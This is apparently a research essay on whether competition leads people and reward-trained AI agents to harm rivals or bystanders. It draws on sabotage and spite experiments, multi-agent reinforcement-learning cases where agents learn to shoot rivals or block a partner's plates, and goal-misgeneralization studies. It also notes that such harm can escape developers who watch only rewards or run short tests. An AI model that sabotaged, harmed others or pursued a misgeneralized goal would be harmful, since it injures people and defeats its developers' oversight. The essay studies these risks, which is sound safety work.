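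Training a large model twice to test a finding directly is expensive, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In either case, a developer can extrapolate from earlier agents to later ones. The same three questions apply, but the answers are easier to defend because two agents usually have more in common with each other than either has with a person.

Human findings are therefore mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses about agents. Trott describes a similar approach to animal research, in which a result in one species is a hypothesis to test in another. To test the anger explanation, for instance, researchers could compare an agent's behaviour after defeats and after victories, and check whether any difference remains when the record of the match is removed. The hot sauce task suggests choosing a victim who took no part in the contest. The wide spread of results in Huber and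 colleagues' project is a reason to try many kinds of contest before concluding that competition is harmless. If the results of such a test conflict with the human evidence, the test should count for more, provided its conditions resemble those in which the agent will work.

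## Rewards that depend on a rival's loss

The simplest reason for competitors to harm each other is that it helps them win. A runner who trips the favourite may win the race, whether or not the runner is angry. This explanation assumes only that competitors respond to the prize, so it should apply to any agent that learns from reward.

### When harm pays

Suppose that n players each have a score, and that each player's payoff is its own score minus α times the average score of the others:

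$$u_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

Here x is a player's score, u is the player's payoff, and α sets how much the rivals' scores matter. If α is 0, only the player's own score counts. If α is 1, the payoff is the player's lead over the average rival.

Now let one player take d points from one rival at a cost of c points to itself. Its own score falls by c, and the average score of its rivals falls by d/(n−1). The harm therefore pays when

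$$\frac{\alpha d}{n-1} > c$$

If α = 1, d = 3 and c = 1, an attacker in a two-player game gains 3 and loses 1, a net gain of 2. With eleven players, the same attack lowers the rivals' average by only 0.3, so the attacker ends up 0.7 worse off. The attacker breaks even with four players.

The attack fails with eleven players because most of the benefit goes to bystanders. Each of the nine players who did nothing gains 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from the victim's loss and 0.1 from the points the attacker gives up. The payoffs still add up to zero, so a zero-sum game does not by itself make harm worthwhile. A player can do better by waiting for someone else to attack. But an attack that takes d points from every rival at once lowers their average by d, however many rivals there are.

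The rule is slightly different when prizes depend on rank. If the winner gets a prize M and everyone else gets m, a competitor gains from harming a rival when the resulting increase in their own chance of winning, multiplied by M − m, exceeds the cost of doing the harm. A competitor can therefore gain by harming a close rival even in a large field, but gains nothing by harming someone far behind.

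The net gain is also the average change in an agent's return from attacking. Policy-gradient training would therefore make the attack more likely in the two-player game and less likely in the eleven-player game. In two-player self-play, both sides would learn to attack. Each would lose 4 points, 1 for attacking and 3 from the other's attack, but the difference between their scores would stay the same. A developer who watched only the reward would see no change, because the damage appears only in the scores.

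### Sabotage for a prize

Saboteurs at work usually hide what they do, so economists have little reliable data on them. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment with 336 students in Germany. In the main version, an employer and three workers stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round the employer chose a contract, and each worker then chose a level of effort from 0 to 100 and a level of sabotage from 0 to 50. Each point of effort added one unit to the worker's own output, and each point of sabotage took one unit from the output of each of the other two workers. Luck raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60 units, and the worker with the highest output won the larger prize.

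Sabotage cost the worker s²/20 in the experiment's currency, where s is the number of points. The first point was therefore almost free, and each further point cost more. If all three workers behave alike, one more point of sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120, because luck varies evenly over a range of 120 units. That is worth Δ/120, where Δ is the gap between the prizes. The marginal cost of sabotage is s/10. A worker who cares only about money should continue until the two are equal, which gives

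$$s^* = \frac{\Delta}{12}$$

At the largest prize gap, 192, theory predicts 56 points of effort and 16 of sabotage from each worker. Each worker's two rivals would together destroy 32 of the 56 units that the worker's effort produces, and everyone would still have a one-in-three chance of winning.

| Prize gap | Predicted sabotage | Observed increase over fixed pay |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 4.4 |
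| 96 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 16 | 8.2 |

Sabotage rose by 0.041 points per unit of prize gap, about half the predicted 0.083. The smallest gap had roughly the predicted effect, but making it four times as large added less than 4 points. So the existence of a contest seems to have mattered about as much as the size of the prize. However, the estimates could partly reflect employers' reactions to sabotage, because employers chose the prize gaps and might have switched to a different contract when their workers sabotaged each other heavily.

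Incentives also don't explain why workers sabotaged each other under fixed pay, when it cost them money and could not win them anything. They chose an average of 5.7 points of sabotage, compared with 11.0 in tournaments. This is less puzzling given that five or six points cost less than one euro cent, and that careless choices could only raise the average because nobody could choose less than zero. The instructions also avoided the word "sabotage" and just asked workers to choose two numbers.

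In another version, the instructions did call it sabotage. The average under fixed pay fell to 2.3, although the statistical evidence for that drop is weak. In tournaments, the average fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The word may have put people off pointless sabotage more than profitable sabotage.

Communication made a larger difference. When all four members of a group could exchange messages, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, partly because these groups often agreed on fixed pay. Employers chose fixed pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% without messages. The messages no longer had a clear effect on sabotage in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

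### Harm that earns nothing

Some people sabotage others even when rank has no effect on pay. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) paid French students a flat 1 euro per round to decode numbers into letters. The students worked in groups of three, with new co-workers in each of ten rounds, and could read a magazine instead of working. In some sessions they saw how the group ranked and could then pay 5 cents for every point they took off a co-worker's score. The victim lost no money and did not find out who had done it.

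Over the ten rounds, 34.7% of the students who had the option to sabotage used it at least once. The share was 51.4% when the screen showed a gold medal for first place and a donkey hat for last. Sabotage was unusual in any single round, at 7% without the symbols and 14% with them. Without the symbols, students who sabotaged spent about a fifth of that round's pay on it.

Most of this sabotage seems to come from a desire for rank. Students mainly targeted the person directly above them or someone with the same score, whereas a student who simply enjoyed doing harm would have had no reason to be selective. But students also sabotaged more after being sabotaged themselves, even though they had new co-workers by then and could not know who was responsible. Charness and colleagues call this blind revenge.

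In other sessions, students could instead pay the same price to raise their own score. Without the symbols, 35.0% did so at least once, almost the same share as for sabotage. No session offered both options, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would harm a rival when they could improve their rank just as much by raising their own score.

The condition for profitable harm can still describe these students if their payoff includes the pleasure of a high rank as well as money. Then α is positive for them even though their pay does not depend on anyone else's score. An agent trained from scratch starts with no such preference. If its reward were the flat wage minus the cost of sabotage, every act of sabotage would lower its return, and training would make sabotage rarer. Showing the agent its rank would not change that. A language model may respond differently, because it has learned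 from many stories about people who take pride in winning or feel humiliated by losing.

Even rank can't explain everything people do. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had 116 people, mostly students, bet against a computer in groups of four. Two people in each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end of the betting, these two had about £11 each and the other two had about £6 each. Everyone could then anonymously destroy the others' money, paying between 2p and 25p of their own for each pound destroyed. Nobody could profit from this, and there was no later round in which a reputation for toughness could help.

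In the main sessions, 62.5% of participants destroyed some money, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings. Price had surprisingly little effect. About the same share of people destroyed money at every price, and the amount they destroyed fell clearly only at 25p.

Fairness seems to have mattered, since poorer participants targeted the arbitrary gifts more than money won by betting. Richer participants may have been retaliating in advance. One explained that he expected the others to "fry" him, so he fried them first, though this could not protect him because everyone decided at the same time. Zizzo and Oswald could not cleanly separate envy, fairness and retaliation as motives.

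The 62.5% may not be a good measure of everyday malice. The researchers encouraged people to practise destroying money on screen before the real decision, and some may have concluded that destroying money was the point of the exercise. Final balances could not fall below zero, so anyone who expected to lose everything could destroy money for free. More than a quarter of participants ended up with nothing, though those among them who destroyed money destroyed only slightly more than others did. Other experiments have produced very different results. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* pools 127 results from money-burning games and attributes over 99% of the variation between them to real differences rather than chance.

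Each person also gambled alone rather than against the others, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people destructive. It does suggest that many people bring resentment or a sense of fairness into contests. Someone who sabotages a rival to win a prize may also be acting on these motives, and a trained agent need not have anything like them.

### Harm without relative reward

An agent can also profit from harm when its reward does not mention rivals at all. In Gathering, the apple-picking game of Leibo and colleagues, only an agent's own apples counted, so α was 0, yet the agents still learned to shoot each other when apples were scarce. To cover such cases, the condition needs another term, g, for what the attacker's own score gains from the harm:

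$$g + \frac{\alpha d}{n-1} > c$$

Shooting in Gathering took only time that an agent could have spent picking apples. The gain g grows when apples become scarcer or a hit removes the rival for longer, and the agents also fired more under these conditions. The agents were small networks in a very simple world, but the calculation does not depend on network size.

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance to reduce the pressure towards spite. This sets α to 0 but leaves g unchanged, so agents that compete for scarce resources, as in Gathering, could still benefit from harming their rivals.

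They also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others, which makes α negative. With two players and α = −1, each player's payoff is the sum of both scores. Harming the other player then raises the attacker's payoff only if g is greater than c + d, meaning that the attacker's gain exceeds the two players' combined losses. Shooting would rarely meet this condition in Gathering, because one agent is unlikely to pick more apples alone than two agents can pick together.

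### Sabotage in cooperative games

Developers sometimes deliberately reward an agent for making another agent fail, because this can expose the other agent's weaknesses, which further training can then correct. This works well in zero-sum games, where making the opponent lose is the same as winning. In a cooperative game the players share one score, so an agent can only make its partner fail by failing too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studied what agents learn from such rewards.

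In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together by serving dishes. Adversarial diversity, a training method meant to produce policies that cook in different ways, rewards each policy for scoring high with a copy of itself and low with the other policy. Agents trained this way scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other.

Agents paired with the other policy scored low because they stood in front of the plate dispenser and kept their partner from finishing a dish, not because the two policies had incompatible ways of cooking. When Lauffer and colleagues trained agents with a method designed to prevent sabotage, the agents scored 240 in both pairings. The kitchen evidently allowed little variation in cooking style, and blocking the plates was an easier way to get the low score that training rewarded.

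In another test, two agents collected coins on a grid. Lauffer and colleagues added a square that took 0.1 points from both agents for every step that either stood on it. They trained agents with CoMeDi, an earlier method intended to prevent sabotage, which also rewards low scores between different policies. The agents learned to stand on the square deliberately when paired with the other policy.

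Training rewarded the agent for a low joint score in that pairing, not for points in the game. It therefore gave up nothing that its training had rewarded, although accepting a loss of points in order to impose one on its partner looks like spite. A simple adversary, whose reward is the negative of its partner's score, is an even clearer case. Its own points do not count, so the loss c drops out of the calculation and any harm to its partner raises its reward. In a version of the coin game where agents could not see each other, such adversaries reduced every partner's score to zero by not collecting coins.

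Whether blocking the plates counts as aggression depends on what the task is. If the task is to cook, a harmless action would have worked better. If the task is to get the training reward, the agent had to lower the joint score, and blocking the plates was an effective way to do that.

Lauffer and colleagues prevent sabotage by separating the two goals. Each agent trains with a partner, called a manipulator, and tries only to raise its own score in the game. The manipulator can pursue the adversarial goal only by influencing which strategies the agent learns, and the developers discard it after training. Separating the goals keeps the agent's policy sensible with at least one possible partner. This rules out standing in front of the plates, which is not sensible with any partner.

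The resulting behaviour can still lower scores a lot. One adversary trained this way moved counterclockwise around the kitchen, while its partner had learned to expect clockwise movement. They got in each other's way and scored 4.6, although the partner had scored 240 with a copy of itself. This behaviour has an advantage over sabotage, because the partner can learn to deal with someone who walks the other way round but can't learn to serve food without plates.

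### What the payoff predicts for agents

The tournament findings carry over to agents better than the findings on status and money burning, because they can be predicted from the payoff alone. If sabotage raises the expected reward, training will tend to favour it, whether the learner is a small network or a language model. By the same reasoning, an agent trained from scratch should not give up its own points to destroy a stranger's if doing so brings it no reward. If an agent does this anyway, something other than the payoff must be the cause, perhaps its earlier training.

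The size of the human effect is a poor guide, however. Harbring and Irlenbusch's students responded to larger prizes only about half as strongly as theory predicts, and they had 30 rounds to learn. An agent may play millions of rounds and come much closer to the behaviour that pays best. It may also have no reluctance to sabotage, since a policy whose only input is a grid of coloured squares can't react to the word. Training might weaken a language model's reaction to the word if sabotage keeps earning reward.

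An agent may also sabotage less than its reward predicts, because it can't learn that blocking the plate dispenser increases its reward if it never happens to block it. Seeing no sabotage in a short test is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is harmless, because an agent that is more capable or trained for longer might discover sabotage.

For language models, it also matters whether the incentive is part of training or only part of the instructions. If a prompt promises a prize to the highest-ranked model, the model will pursue it only if earlier training gave it a tendency to do so. The condition for profitable harm predicts a model's behavior much better when the model was trained with the prize as its reward.

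Even then, it predicts behaviour only while the incentive lasts. If a developer moves a trained agent to a task where both α and g are zero, the agent no longer gains by harming its rival. But the move does not change the agent's parameters, so we can't tell from the new payoff whether the agent will stop doing harm.

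## Habits built by reward, in people and in from-scratch agents

An agent may keep doing harm after the reward for it stops, because training has made it a habit. People also tend to repeat actions that bring them something good, which psychologists call reinforcement, and the resulting habits can later appear in situations where they were never rewarded. Of the routes from competition to harm, people and trained agents most plausibly share this one. It requires only learning from reward and some resemblance between the contest and the later situation, not anger, pride or loyalty to a side.

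### Aggression that works

*Assertive Behavior in Children* (Patterson, Littman and Bricker, 1967) examined how aggression is reinforced in nursery schools, where it is common. The researchers recorded children's attacks on each other and how victims and teachers reacted. When a victim gave in, for example by letting go of a toy, the attacker tended to repeat the same kind of attack on the same child. When the victim hit back or a teacher stepped in, the attacker was more likely to switch to another kind of attack or another victim. Some children seldom attacked anyone at first but were frequent targets. Those who fought back successfully went on to start more fights.

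These former targets come closest to showing spillover, because they first learned that hitting back works and then began to hit without being provoked.

But the researchers only watched the children and did not control which victims gave in. An attacker may return to the same child because the two are still quarrelling over a tricycle, and might have returned whatever the victim did. It is also unclear whether the attackers were rewarded by getting the toy or by seeing another child back down. An agent can easily get points for taking a toy, but it gets a reward for making someone back down only if a developer wrote one.

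Reinforcement does not explain the results of the short laboratory experiments well. The racing game in Adachi and Willoughby's hot sauce study rewarded driving rather than harm, and 12 minutes is very little time to form a habit. Some players of the card game Saboteur practised harm, but they did not treat a stranger detectably more harshly afterwards. Habits are more likely to matter over years of competing, where the surveys of teenagers found weak links that may or may not be causal.

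### How a habit reaches a new situation

An invented example shows how a habit can spread without any hostility. Suppose an agent meets others one at a time and either harms them or leaves them alone. Its policy uses two cues, r for "rival present" and s for "scoreboard visible", each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The log-odds of harm are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1 + w_r\, r + w_s\, s$$

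where p is the probability of harm. Both weights start at 0, so the untrained agent does harm 27% of the time in every situation.

Now a developer trains it on a game in which harm pays. For this policy, the policy-gradient update after an act of harm is

$$\Delta w_r \propto (R-b)(1-p)\,r \qquad\qquad \Delta w_s \propto (R-b)(1-p)\,s$$

where R is the return and b the baseline, as before. (If the agent did no harm, −p replaces 1 − p.) In the game, the rival and the scoreboard always appear together, so r and s are both 1 and the two weights receive identical updates. If they gain 3 between them, each gains 1.5. The agent then does harm 88% of the time in the game. When it meets a rival with no scoreboard in sight, it does harm 62% of the time, although no one has ever rewarded it for that.

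Suppose the training also includes encounters with rivals where there is no scoreboard, and harming those rivals lowers the agent's reward. The games raise both weights, while these encounters lower only the rival weight. The rival weight may then end up at 0 and the scoreboard weight at 3.

| Invented situation | Untrained | Trained on games only | Trained on games and on rivals outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
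| Rival and scoreboard | 27% | 88% | 88% |
| Rival, no scoreboard | 27% | 62% | 27% |
| Scoreboard, no rival | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Neither | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The two trained agents behave identically in the game, so a developer who watched only games couldn't tell them apart. The broader training stops the spillover to rivals outside the game, but it also makes the agent harm anyone it meets near a scoreboard, such as a colleague in an office with a sales ranking on the wall. Preventing that would require training encounters that include scoreboards but no rivals.

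In this example the rate of harm to a stranger with no scoreboard nearby stays at 27%, because training leaves the constant at −1. Real networks also have parameters that affect behaviour in every situation. If training on games could change the constant too, the constant and both weights would receive the same updates, and each would gain 1. The rate of harm in the game would still be 88%, but it would be 73% towards a rival without a scoreboard and 50% towards a stranger without one. The hot sauce task tests for this last kind of spillover.

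### When the reward stops

A habit that is no longer rewarded usually fades in people and animals, a process called extinction. The behavior can get worse before it fades. In *Extinction-Induced Aggression* (1966), Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake described how animals may turn aggressive when a reward stops. The policy-gradient update would not produce such an outburst, because a missing reward only makes the agent's recent actions less likely.

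The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reports an experiment in which people came to care about someone whose joy had become linked to their own rewards, and kept caring after the rewards stopped. In a zero-sum contest, a player's reward coincides with the opponent's disappointment, so players might learn to enjoy a rival's disappointment in the same way. The experiment did not test this, and the reverse effect may be weaker or absent.

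Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on models of the brain, points out in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people never stop learning, so a learned desire soon disappears if it no longer predicts reward. If developers deploy an agent with fixed parameters, as they often do, a harmful habit can't fade this way.

Further training may not remove the habit. In the invented example, if the agent met rivals it could harm without losing reward, the rival weight would stay at about 1.5 and the rate of harm at about 62%, because the updates for and against such harm cancel on average. Training will remove the habit only if harming rivals reduces the agent's reward, and will remove it slowly if the reduction is small.

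Agents that estimate the value of each action, like the apple-pickers in Gathering, can lose the habit more easily. Once the estimated value of a useless shot falls even slightly below that of picking an apple, the agent normally picks the apple. So whether a habit survives depends partly on the training algorithm, and a comparison between two groups of students has no obvious equivalent to that.

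### Skills that leave the game

From-scratch agents can apply what they learn in a contest to other settings. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to wrestle. The winner of a sumo match got +1,000 and the loser got −1,000, and both robots got −1,000 for a draw. Early in training, they also got rewards for standing and for staying near the middle of the ring. The robots learned to charge at each other, to step aside at the edge, and to knock opponents over with their heads.

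The researchers then set the inputs that normally describe a trained wrestler's opponent to zero and exposed the wrestler to gusts of wind, which it had never encountered. For comparison, they did the same to an agent trained only to walk. Each trial lasted up to 500 steps, with no wind for the first 50.

| Wind force | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before the sumo agent fell | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
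| Steps before the walking agent fell | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

The wrestler stayed up about twice as long as the walkers in the weakest wind, but only about 30% longer in the strongest. *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's summary of the work, exaggerates when it says the walkers would fall over immediately. A natural explanation for the wrestler's advantage is that a gust and a shove give the policy similar cues. Both disturb the robot's joints and balance in much the same way, and the policy receives the joint angles and speeds as inputs.

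The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the wrestler had practised staying upright while being pushed and the walker had practised moving forward. An agent trained to stand while a machine shoved it at random might have done just as well. The wind test also doesn't show whether the wrestler would keep shoving outside a match, because there was no other figure to shove. To find out, researchers could place a motionless second figure beside the wrestler, end the match, and count how often the wrestler knocks the figure down. The agent trained against random shoves would be a good control.

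Other results in the same work suggest that a fighting habit may be narrow. Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for a long time against one opponent became good at beating that kind of opponent but did badly against others, even ones that differed only in their random starting weights. If a way of attacking doesn't work on an unfamiliar wrestler, it may not carry over to a bystander either. To counter this narrowness, the researchers trained several policies together and drew each opponent from the whole group. Humanoid wrestlers trained this way did clearly better against separately trained ones, but four-legged wrestlers gained little.

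Training an agent against many different opponents could make a harmful habit worse. The agent can't rely on the quirks of one opponent, so it has to respond to what they all share, which may be little more than having a body within reach. Bystanders share that too. The variety that makes the agent a better competitor could therefore also make its aggression less selective, unless the training includes some bodies that it isn't rewarded for attacking.

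The AI company DeepMind trained agents on a much more varied set of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that learned without human demonstrations in XLand, a simulated 3D space with a huge range of computer-generated worlds and multiplayer games. On games held back from training, the agents failed completely only on a small share, which were also impossible for people. Learning from scratch therefore does not have to produce narrow behaviour. But the evaluation measured how well agents achieved their goals, and an agent can be very good at unfamiliar games without showing any restraint towards others.

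Many from-scratch agents could not harm anyone outside their game, whatever habits they had. A Go program is harmless because it can only output moves on a board, so we can't infer from its harmlessness what its policy would do if it had other actions available. The sumo agents are more worrying because their outputs control joints. If a developer connected a similar policy to a physical robot, a habit of charging at whatever is in front of it could injure someone.

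### Learning from the wrong cue

The invented agent with two cues has a well-known counterpart in experiments. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. The only reward is 1 for getting the coin (*CoinRun*, 2023). The standard training levels always have the coin at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward.

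In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues moved the coin to the middle of the level in the video game *CoinRun*. The trained agent typically ignored it and ran to the end, as Langosco and colleagues had found earlier. The agent was still good at dodging obstacles, but it used the skill for something its developers had not intended. More training of the same kind would not obviously help, because the *CoinRun* agents had practised on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, and the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

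Shah and colleagues also trained agents on levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth, and this small variation was enough for the agents to find coins anywhere in the level. By analogy, a developer might need to show an agent only a modest range of the situations in which it should leave others alone. But a CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses its entire reward, whereas an agent that harms a bystander for no reason may lose only a little time, so training would correct the second mistake much more weakly.

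Another experiment is closer to the worry about harm, because in it a means turns into something like an end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze. Each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When they tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the ones it already had.

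Agents could come to knock down rivals for its own sake in the same way. Knocking rivals down is useful in sumo, and the reward for winning is the same whether an agent has learned to "win" or to "knock down whatever is there". An agent could then knock others down where there is nothing to win. However, collecting spare keys harms nobody, and both behaviours appeared in the same kind of maze with the same objects, so this remains a hypothesis about aggression.

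Later work treats such failures as a question of which levels the agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same maze and calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there reduces the agent's reward. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are mostly not distinguishing, because an agent that pursues keys still ends up opening chests, while levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly are, because the agent wastes time on detours. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Developers who look for high-regret levels will tend to find distinguishing ones. For aggression, these would be encounters in which attacking someone earns less reward than leaving them alone.

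Another approach is to keep training the agent in the new setting without giving it any reward information there. *CoinRun* describes an algorithm called ACE that learned the intended goal this way, using levels with the coin in new places. Such a method would be useful against spillover, because developers rarely know in advance every place where a habit might appear. But it would have to work on aggression too, and going to a coin is a much simpler goal than leaving others alone.

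### Does the agent want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training an agent to win does not necessarily make it want to win or want reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led it to do so, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. This doesn't automatically make the robot want the button pressed, because it wasn't acting to get the button pressed when the reward came.

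Selecting for high reward also doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at reward. Turner points out that if the goal is always the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. There are proofs that an algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries enough of the alternatives, and real agents leave most of them untried.

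If Turner is right, developers can't rely on stopping an agent's harmful behavior after a contest by removing the incentive for it. An agent that aimed at reward, and understood its new situation, would stop harming others once harm no longer brought reward. But an agent that has only learned to attack when it sees a rival would continue, because its policy doesn't respond to the absence of a prize.

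Turner later added a note that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern has replied that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, looks ahead and favours moves that it predicts will lead to a win. A planning agent like this could drop a useless attack without retraining if it predicted the new situation correctly. It might also discover a useful attack that it had never tried. The argument about habits is therefore strongest for agents that react directly to what they observe.

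### Are people good evidence about agents?

Turner and Quintin Pope argue that people are the best available evidence about how learning from reward produces values. People are generally intelligent, learn through reward during their lives, and end up caring about real things. A person's genes can't contain a description of that person's children or friends, yet most people love theirs. Fairly crude innate rewards must therefore combine with experience to produce much more specific values, and the same process may work in other learners.

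Turner and Pope disagree with the common objection that evolution made people kind or cruel for reasons that don't apply to machines. They think it confuses where a mechanism came from with how it works. Engineers could learn about flight from birds without repeating the evolution of birds. Similarly, if reward and experience build aggressive habits in a child by some general process, it shouldn't matter that evolution built the child.

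Byrnes accepts that people learn from reward but thinks their social behaviour depends on rewards that AI agents don't get. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part whose workings the genes specify. The second part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that underlie compassion, spite and the sense of justice. According to *Social drives 1*, these drives make some experiences rewarding in themselves, such as seeing a friend happy or an enemy suffer.

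On this view, a contest can change what a person finds rewarding. *Social drives 2*, another essay by Byrnes, gives the example of Alice, who wants pizza, and her sister Beth, who wants sushi, when their parents can buy only one. Beth's preference makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth less as a friend and more as an enemy. A rival who does well in a match also makes things worse for a player, so the same shift could make the rival's defeat pleasant even without a prize. An ordinary from-scratch agent's reward function, however, stays as the developer wrote it, whatever its opponents do.

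A nursery-school child who takes a toy from a friend may enjoy the toy but also feel bad when the friend cries. If the other child is an enemy, the crying may be a further reward. An agent that gets points for the toy neither enjoys the crying nor feels the sympathy that might hold it back. Its habit could be weaker or stronger than the child's, depending on whether that enjoyment or sympathy has more effect on the child.

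Byrnes has several reasons to think these drives are innate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he argues that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing, and that people seem to want it in every culture. Experiments on rodents have also traced some social reactions to particular groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. Experience alone is evidently not enough to produce them. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and that this often ends badly.

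Innate social drives in general have better evidence than the particular circuits Byrnes proposes, which he calls a sketch and supports partly by introspection. The line between innate and learned rewards may also be less sharp than he suggests. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, explores how people might acquire some of their rewards through social learning and conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself. If a victim's surrender becomes rewarding because it usually comes with a toy, the attackers' pleasure in it need not be innate. Some training methods give agents something slightly similar, a learned estimate of future reward that can strengthen an action before the agent scores any points.

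Turner and Pope have the better case on the narrower question of habits, because reinforcement and generalization from shared cues need no social instincts, and agents without such instincts generalize this way in CoinRun. Byrnes is more convincing on how much harm to expect and towards whom, since sympathy and hostility affect both in people. He says that human behaviour could directly predict an AI's behaviour only if the AI were within the human range in every respect, and that otherwise one has to understand how instincts and experience combine. Turner and Pope also want an account of mechanisms rather than a surface comparison, so neither side would accept an average from experiments on students as a forecast for an agent that has never had social relationships.

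## Evolved emotions and group loyalty

Losing makes many people angry, and some dislike the other side before play begins. Prizes alone don't explain these reactions. They seem to draw on innate social drives of the kind Byrnes describes, which developers don't normally write into game-playing programs. If competing leads people to do harm because of anger or loyalty to a side, a trained agent may lack those motives.

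### Anger after a defeat

*Sore Losers?* (Breuer, Scharkow and Quandt, 2015) traces the history of the usual explanation, the frustration-aggression hypothesis. In 1939, Dollard and colleagues claimed that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. They defined frustration as an event that keeps a person from reaching a goal, not as the feeling that follows. Berkowitz weakened the claim in 1989, arguing that a blocked goal inclines people to aggression only to the extent that it makes them feel bad.

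The older definition of frustration fits a chess program as well as a person, since an opponent can keep either from winning. Berkowitz's version is more plausible, because people often take setbacks calmly, but it requires a bad feeling or an internal state with the same effect.

Breuer and colleagues had people play a ten-minute soccer video game against a trained player who posed as another participant. He won or lost as instructed, and was either friendly or sarcastic about the participant's play. Each participant then chose how many seconds of unpleasant noise, from 1 to 9, the same opponent would hear if he lost a round of a reaction game. In the first round, participants who had lost the soccer game chose 3.3 seconds on average and those who had won chose 2.4, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The opponent's sarcasm made no significant difference (3.1 seconds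 when he was sarcastic, 2.7 when he was friendly).

Both results are imprecise because the analysis included only 76 people. A rough 95% interval for the effect of trash-talking runs from −0.5 to 1.3 seconds, so trash-talking could matter as much as losing. The taunts were also mild, partly because the researchers didn't want anyone to assault their confederate.

Before the noise task, participants rated how angry, irritated, ashamed and frustrated they had felt. In standardized units, the path from losing to these feelings was 0.53, and the path from the feelings to longer noise was 0.28. Their product, the indirect effect, was about 0.15, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.33. The plain correlation between losing and noise was 0.23, so bad feelings could account for much of the effect. But the researchers randomly assigned defeats, not feelings, so irritable people may both report more anger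 and choose longer blasts.

Other work suggests different mediators. Breuer and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Schmierbach in which playing a violent shooting game competitively led to more aggressive thoughts because players had been planning violent moves. Schmierbach detected no role for frustration. Leftover physical arousal is another candidate, but Breuer and colleagues did not measure it.

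The soccer experiment also doesn't show that aggression spills over to outsiders. The victim was the opponent who had just won, so participants may have been retaliating. Because everyone competed, the experiment also can't show that competing raises aggression overall. If losing raises aggression as much as winning lowers it, a two-player contest has no effect on average, even though the loser becomes more aggressive.

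### Violence after a televised defeat

Contests can upset people who only watch them. *Family Violence and Football* (Card and Dahl, 2010) compared police reports of domestic violence with the results of Sunday American football games, using data on six professional teams and more than 750 police agencies over 12 years. When the local team lost a game that bookmakers had expected it to win by at least 4 points, reports of men attacking their wives or girlfriends at home rose by about 10%. Neither losses in games expected to be close nor unexpected wins had a significant effect.

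Once the bookmakers' forecast is taken into account, which team wins is close to random, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Card and Dahl explain the pattern with a simple model. If p is the probability of a home win before the game, a quarrel turns violent with probability

$$h_{\text{loss}} = h_0 + \alpha p \qquad\qquad h_{\text{win}} = h_0 - \beta(1-p)$$

Here h₀ is the risk without any emotional shock, α is the strength of the reaction to bad news, and β is the strength of the reaction to good news. A defeat adds 0.8α to the risk if the team had an 80% chance of winning, but only 0.2α if it had a 20% chance. Since unexpected wins didn't reduce violence, β appears to be close to zero.

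The timing fits a brief burst of anger. For games that began at 1 p.m., violence rose between 3 and 6 p.m., around the end of the game. For games that began at 4 p.m., it rose between 6 and 9 p.m. Violence did not rise significantly in the next three hours in either case. An unexpected defeat by a traditional rival raised violence by about 20%, compared with 8% for other opponents.

The victims had no part in the contest, and the attackers gained nothing in it by hurting them. In an earlier version of the paper, Card and Dahl (2009) concluded that at least some family violence is a breakdown of control and not a calculated means to an end. This spillover is very serious, but it comes from watching a defeat, so it is weak evidence of what practice at competing does to the competitors.

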